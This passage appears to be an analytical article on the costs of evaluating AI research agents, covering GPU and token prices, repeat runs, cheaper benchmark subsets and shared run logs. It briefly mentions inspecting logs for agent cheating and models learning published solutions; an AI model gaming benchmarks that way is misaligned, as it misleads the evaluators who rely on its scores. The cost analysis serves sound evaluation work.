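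Hugging Face's other purpose for running each task eight times is to show whether an agent succeeds every time, which an average hides. The article cites τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, on which performance can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed in all eight runs only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of the time, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Someone who plans to rely on an agent needs to know how consistently it succeeds, and measuring success across eight runs directly requires at least eight runs per task.

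### Hardware

An evaluator pays for every GPU attached to a run, even if the agent doesn't use it. GPT-4o did not use a second A10 on MLE-bench, but adding one would raise the GPU cost of a pass from $2,700 to $5,400.

Even the GPUs an agent uses sit idle while it thinks between experiments. The 32 H100s that METR gave each speedrun agent cost $80 an hour, so each minute that they all sit idle costs $1.33. By comparison, a turn with Opus 5.5 costs about 4 cents in tokens with a cached record of 100,000 tokens. Agents with this much hardware should therefore think while experiments are running, and METR's tools allow this by letting them launch several experiments at once.

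More GPUs don't have to cost more if they shorten the run. Suppose the agent spends two hours writing code and reading results, and its experiments need eight GPU-hours of training that it can divide perfectly among any number of GPUs. If the evaluator rents n GPUs for the whole run, the total is

GPU-hours = n × 2 + 8

If a task takes ten hours on one GPU, and the agent spends two of them writing and reading, eight GPUs can cut the other eight hours to one. The task then takes three hours but uses 24 GPU-hours instead of ten, so the bill is 2.4 times as high. Without the two hours of writing and reading, eight GPUs would cost the same as one. If the agent keeps working until a fixed limit of ten hours, as it does under many protocols, eight GPUs use 80 GPU-hours.

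An H100 is faster than an A10 but costs 1.67 times as much per hour, so it saves money only if it finishes the run more than 1.67 times as fast. If the runs still take 24 hours, the upgrade raises the GPU cost of an MLE-bench pass from $2,700 to $4,500, though the agent can run more or larger experiments in that time.

Renting GPUs only for the experiments avoids most of the waste. In the shadow evaluations, the TabPFN agent spent $69 on GPUs in six days, while a single A100 running throughout would have cost $288. The Personas agent used three A100s at once for one experiment and spent $392 in total, while running three A100s for the full six days would have cost $864. This approach depends on GPUs being available when the agent needs them, and it makes the agent responsible for turning them off.

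Under the cost formula, twice the time, twice the GPUs and three passes turn MLE-bench's $2,700 of GPU time into $32,400.

### Prices over time

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of running a benchmark fell between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score. It calculates cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price. The cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and about 12 a year on competition maths.

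Research agents have more in common with the study's third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. The estimated cost reduction there is a factor of 4.7 a year, but it comes from only 13 data points. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 would mean that the cost rose, so the data can't rule out an increase. Gundlach and colleagues also say their analysis leaves out newer agentic benchmarks, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

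The same study found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once because the best models are larger and generate more text before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the bill is ten times higher. GPQA-Diamond scores improved only about half as fast with cost held constant.

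Epoch AI estimates that prices are falling by a factor of 13 a year, while *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) puts the fall at about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Epoch's figure follows the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, while Zhu's follows posted prices per token across the market for models of equal capability.

Zhu's figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 59% a year. Two months account for half of the fall, and there was no fall between January and July 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so nearly all of the saving came from new models that offered more for a similar price.

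Zhu also tried to estimate the cost per completed task, which matters more to an evaluator than the cost per token. The estimate couldn't show whether that cost had risen or fallen, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's trend, so they neither confirm nor refute the factor of 13.

The prices customers actually pay have fallen too. US businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, cited in Fortune (2026). But frontier models' share of their usage also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% in September, so some of the saving probably came from switching to cheaper models. A company can switch when a cheaper model is good enough, but anyone measuring what the best model can do has to pay for that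 model.

Better models may also take on longer tasks. Epoch AI agrees with the argument that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes new tasks possible largely because models learn to make good use of longer outputs. It adds that harder tasks often require more steps anyway. If the number of turns doubles and the scaffold resends the whole record each turn, total input quadruples, so the price per input token has to fall by three quarters to keep input costs constant.

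Testing a flagship model has become cheaper, at least for a fixed amount of text. In 2024, the 127.5 million input and 15 million output tokens that o1-preview used in one pass of MLE-bench cost about $2,800. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices of $8 and $40 per million, the same tokens would cost $1,620 without caching. With the A10 GPUs still at $2,700, the pass would cost $4,320, and the GPUs' share would rise from half to 63%. Cheaper tokens don't lower the GPU cost, and GPU rents have been rising in 2026.

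## What cheaper versions save and what they no longer measure

Many people who want to test agents can't afford the full benchmarks. Hugging Face says that academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run into technical problems. One pass of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, has cost as much as $2,829, which can be more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

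Comparing many agents costs far more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. That paid for one pass of each combination, and eight passes would cost around $320,000. By April 2026 the project had stopped adding new models so that it could work on reliability.

When outsiders can't rerun a benchmark, nobody independent checks a developer's claims about its own model. Hugging Face warns that testing could end up concentrated in the companies that build the models. The risk is real for the strongest models, but Hugging Face's list of who is priced out is too broad. The UK's AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps, according to the same article, and a pass of PaperBench with an open model costs about $1,800. Donated credits can help, as they did when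 Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but then the tester depends on the company whose model it is testing.

### What each reduction cuts

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) tests three agents on nine competitions, with ten runs for each version of an agent. The study took over a thousand runs, so it kept each one cheap by using the small model GPT-5-mini and running for two hours on 22 processor cores. Frontier models cost roughly ten times as much per token and would have brought the bill to tens of thousands of dollars.

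The researchers kept the repeats and gave up long runs, GPUs and strong models. All nine competitions use tabular data, which suits short runs on CPUs. The results may not hold for agents that train image or language models.

The table sorts the main reductions by what they cut.

| Cut | Example | Saving | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | MLE-bench Lite, 22 of 75 competitions | about $3,900 of $5,500 per pass | all Medium and High competitions |
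| Hours | 4 hours instead of 24 on MLE-bench | up to 1,500 of 1,800 GPU-hours | about a third of the competitions in which ScienceFlow's agent eventually won a medal |
| GPUs | four Lite competitions on one H20 | three quarters of the GPU-hours | the agent can't choose or build the model |
| Execution | PaperBench Code-Dev | about $5,500 of $9,700 per pass | whether the code runs (r = 0.48 with the full score) |
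| Judge | GPT-4o-mini instead of o3-mini on PaperBench | $1,160 of $1,320 per pass | F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.59 |
| Repeats | one pass of MLE-bench instead of three | $11,000 of $16,500 per agent | standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.4 points |
| Fresh baselines | published scores for ML-Master 2.0's ten rivals | up to $81,000 of GPU time | equal hardware and time limits |
| Agent's model | GPT-5-mini instead of a frontier model | about 90% of the price per token | whether the result holds for strong models |

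Developers often combine these cuts, and the savings multiply. Three full passes of MLE-bench take up to 5,400 GPU-hours, while one pass of Lite with a 12-hour limit takes up to 264, about a twentieth as many. But a single lucky medal then raises the score by 4.5 percentage points, which can look like progress.

Running fewer tasks can also free up compute for repeat runs. *MLE-STAR* (2025) uses Lite because the full set is expensive, whereas *Pro² Agent* uses the full set for the headline score and three passes of Lite to compare versions of the agent. Three Lite passes take up to 1,584 GPU-hours, slightly less than one full pass. This division is sensible because detecting a small difference between two versions depends more on repeat runs than on a variety of tasks.

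Repeat runs aren't always worth the compute, however. Chen and colleagues ran AiScientist on Lite three times with each of two models, and it won 18 medals every time. The second and third runs together took up to 1,056 GPU-hours per model. Nobody could have known in advance that the totals would match, though, and the medals may have come from different competitions each time.

*EvalResearchBench* (2026), in which agents design tests for other models, gave each of its nine agents only one three-hour attempt. Each attempt could cost up to $100 for the agent's own tokens and another $100 for trial tests. If the $120 limit on independent assessment applies to each submission, the nine attempts cost at most $2,880, and two more per agent would add at most $5,760. With only one attempt per agent, it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects ability or luck.

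A published baseline can distort a comparison if it was run with a different model. With GLM-5, AiScientist won medals in 81.8% of its runs on Lite. That is six points above ML-Master 2.0's published score of 75.8%, which comes from a different model, but almost 17 points above the 65.2% ML-Master 2.0 scored when Chen and colleagues reran it with GLM-5. The rerun took up to 1,584 H20-hours, or about $2,400 at the A10 price, plus the cost of tokens.

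Some hardware savings barely change the test. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) gives the agent up to five hours to work and, as in the week-long trials, provides GPUs only for its experiments. It is unclear how much this saves, because the published GPU-hours are budgets, not measured use.

### How far a benchmark can shrink

Shortening question-and-answer tests can save most of their computation. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) cut HELM's computation by a factor of up to 200 by testing every model a little and then testing only the higher-ranked ones further, because precise ranks matter most near the top. On seven newer models, the ranks stayed very close to those from the full test. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 of the 14,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to predict the full score with an average error of about two points.

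Agent benchmarks shrink much less. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. The reason comes from the statistics of exams. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the information the result gives about its ability is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

If an agent has probability p of passing a task, the variance of its pass/fail result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a task with even odds and about 0.05 for one with a 5% chance of success. Five very hard tasks therefore provide about as much information as one of medium difficulty, but cost five times as much if every task has the same price.

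The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, which makes a pass 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if costs fall in proportion. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. Ndzomga also tested how well small subsets rank agents whose scaffolds weren't used to choose the tasks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the subsets ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly. Scores were much harder to predict, so a reduced benchmark can show which agent is better but not reliably by how much.

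Whether 90% is good enough depends on how close the agents' scores are. In Chen and colleagues' PaperBench results with GLM-5, AiScientist beat the older scaffolds, BasicAgent and IterativeAgent, on all 20 papers. Grading any one paper would have been enough to identify the best agent, at about $42 per agent instead of $832. The two older scaffolds were much closer, with BasicAgent averaging 22.6% and IterativeAgent 22.4%. IterativeAgent scored higher on 12 papers, and leaving out a single paper, about pruning language models, would have put it 0.8 points ahead overall.

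Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested partial benchmark runs by replaying completed benchmarks with some results hidden. A partial run counted as sufficient if it picked the wrong agent at most 5% of the time, covered every group of tasks and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided.

| Benchmark | Agent's work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
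| AppWorld | operates apps | 15% |
| τ-bench | serves customers | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixes software bugs | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | fixes software bugs | more than 95% |

These shares apply when even the smallest lead counts. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when only leads of more than 5 or 10 points mattered, and 75% was enough when Huang slightly relaxed the rule about covering every group. The fraction of tasks an evaluator can safely run therefore varies with these requirements.

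Researchers also disagree about how to choose the tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a study in which random selection worked well, particularly for new agents. Ndzomga's data suggest that this depends on how many tasks are left. He compared rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when they are identical. With 77 tasks left on GAIA, random selection averaged 0.94 and the filter 0.95. With only 14 left on CORE-Bench, random selection averaged 0.78 and fell to 0.59 in the worst draw, while the filter reached 0.90. Because research benchmarks have few tasks, using a random subset risks ranking agents inaccurately.

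### Why research benchmarks resist shrinking

Benchmark size explains much of the difference. Removing 99% of MMLU's questions would still leave over a hundred, but the same cut would leave MLE-bench with less than one competition. Agent tasks are also poor substitutes for each other. Across Ndzomga's eight benchmarks, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks ranged from only 0.03 to 0.30. The scaffold adds further variation, since a task that distinguishes stronger agents from weaker ones in one scaffold may not do so in another.

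Selecting the tasks can be expensive too. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) considers BenTo, a method from question-and-answer testing in which the number of model calls grows with the square of the number of tasks. For the study's coding benchmark, those calls would have cost more than running every task.

Hugging Face finds no general method for shrinking benchmarks that include training. Much of their cost comes from the model the agent has to train in each task before there is anything to score. One alternative is to do all the training in advance. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for algorithms that search for good neural network designs, used over 100 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips to build a table of results. An algorithm can now look up a design's score without training it. This works because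 the set of possible designs is fixed, whereas a research agent can write any code, so its results can't all be computed in advance.

Although there is no general method, Ndzomga's filter could work on MLE-bench, whose 75 tasks have the yes-or-no results it needs. If it removed 58% of the tasks, the median reduction in his study, a pass with o1-preview would cost about $2,300 instead of $5,500.

But the filter first needs results on the full benchmark from about five to ten agents, and from closer to 15 for stable rankings. If ten of 20 agents run every task and the other ten run 42% of them, the total saving is only 29%.

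Several research benchmarks would also have too few tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four out of 65, and the filter failed there. ResearchGym would probably have the same problem because its tasks are too hard, with one success in 15 runs. RE-Bench's tasks are too easy, since Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 97% of the time.

The right tasks for a cheaper version also change as agents improve. Many of the competitions in MLE-bench Lite may have been moderately difficult in 2024, since o1-preview won medals in about a third of its runs there. The best agents now win medals in over 80% of runs, so a large part of the money spent running Lite on a strong agent goes to confirming medals it was almost certain to win.

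### The argument that budgets are already too small

In a blog post by METR staff, joelbkr argues that many benchmarks understate what agents can do because they give agents too small a budget. On this view, an adequate budget lets an agent continue until its score levels off, or at least until it has cost more than a human would for the same work.

In PaperBench, one of the post's examples, the best human attempts scored about twice as high as the best agent, but the humans had 48 hours and the agents had 12. According to the post, the shorter limit for agents may have been reasonable in 2025, when they stalled after a few hours, but the models of April 2026 would probably make better use of a larger budget. At $100 an hour, 48 hours of expert work costs $4,800, which is 12 times the estimated cost of an o1 run and almost 400 times the cost per paper of AiScientist with GLM-5.

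The gap is also large on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars. If a person costs $300 per problem and an agent $3, giving agents the human budget would raise the cost of running all 19 problems once from $57 to $5,700. METR staff acknowledge this difficulty and don't blame the benchmarks' creators for it.

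Some agents keep improving for many hours. In one competition from MLE-bench Lite, AiScientist ran 74 rounds of experiments over 23 hours and improved its best result 18 times. Across Lite, it started more slowly than Codex but continued to improve after Codex had largely levelled off. A limit of a few hours could therefore have reversed their ranking, which is a more serious problem than lowering every agent's score.

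In many other cases, though, more time or money did little to raise scores. Tripling o1's time on PaperBench added 1.6 points, and IterativeAgent with GLM-5 cost 11 times as much as BasicAgent without scoring higher. In Starace and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 21.0% to 16.1% when IterativeAgent made it work until the time limit, although the new prompts may have suited it badly. In the week-long trials, Opus 4.8 used less than half of its API budget.

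On a set of web tasks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. The agents used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show how either would perform with a larger budget. The leaderboard's comparisons of reasoning effort are better evidence of the effect of spending more, and in most of them higher effort lowered accuracy.

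METR's own work supports part of this reply. In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR (2026) draws agents' scores as flattening sooner than humans' as spending rises, which it describes as accurate for most tasks today. According to the blog post itself, a single attempt on RE-Bench usually levels off, so its argument about RE-Bench depends on keeping the best of many attempts, which requires a score the agent can see. PaperBench agents can't see the rubric, and agents working on an open research question have no score to look at.

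The case for bigger budgets is therefore strongest where an agent can easily check its own progress, and weak where it has to judge whether an idea is any good. Either way, a low score on a small budget shows only what the agent achieved with that budget. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a tester could wrongly conclude from such a score that a model is safe.

### Sharing run logs

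Evaluators can also save money by reusing runs that someone else has paid for, which cuts nothing from the test. Hugging Face describes a company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist all paying to test overlapping models on the same benchmarks. Most of them publish a single score, which the next group can't build on.

A full log is much more useful because, without another run, other researchers can grade the same work with a better judge, look for cheating or study why the agent failed. Ndzomga's study was possible only because two leaderboards had published each agent's result on each task. He recommends that every leaderboard release a file with one row per agent and task, which would cost almost nothing.

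The EvalEval Coalition's shared format comes with a public database. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) reports that by 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. That averages about nine results per model and covers at most around 0.4% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The database requires contributors to supply only a few basic fields. The files with individual answers, tool calls and agent histories are optional. This lets it include older results, though many of them won't be detailed enough to replace a new run. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, which has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different software. An agent's score depends on even more settings, including the scaffold, the hardware and the time limit.

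Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. This seems too strong, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter saves about as much on the benchmarks where it works. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks with training in the loop, where no general method saves as much as reuse. The article also promotes the coalition's own database.

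Old logs can supply the baselines for comparison, but a new model still has to be tested for the first time. If the logs are published, later models may learn the solutions from them, as some had from the speedrun records.
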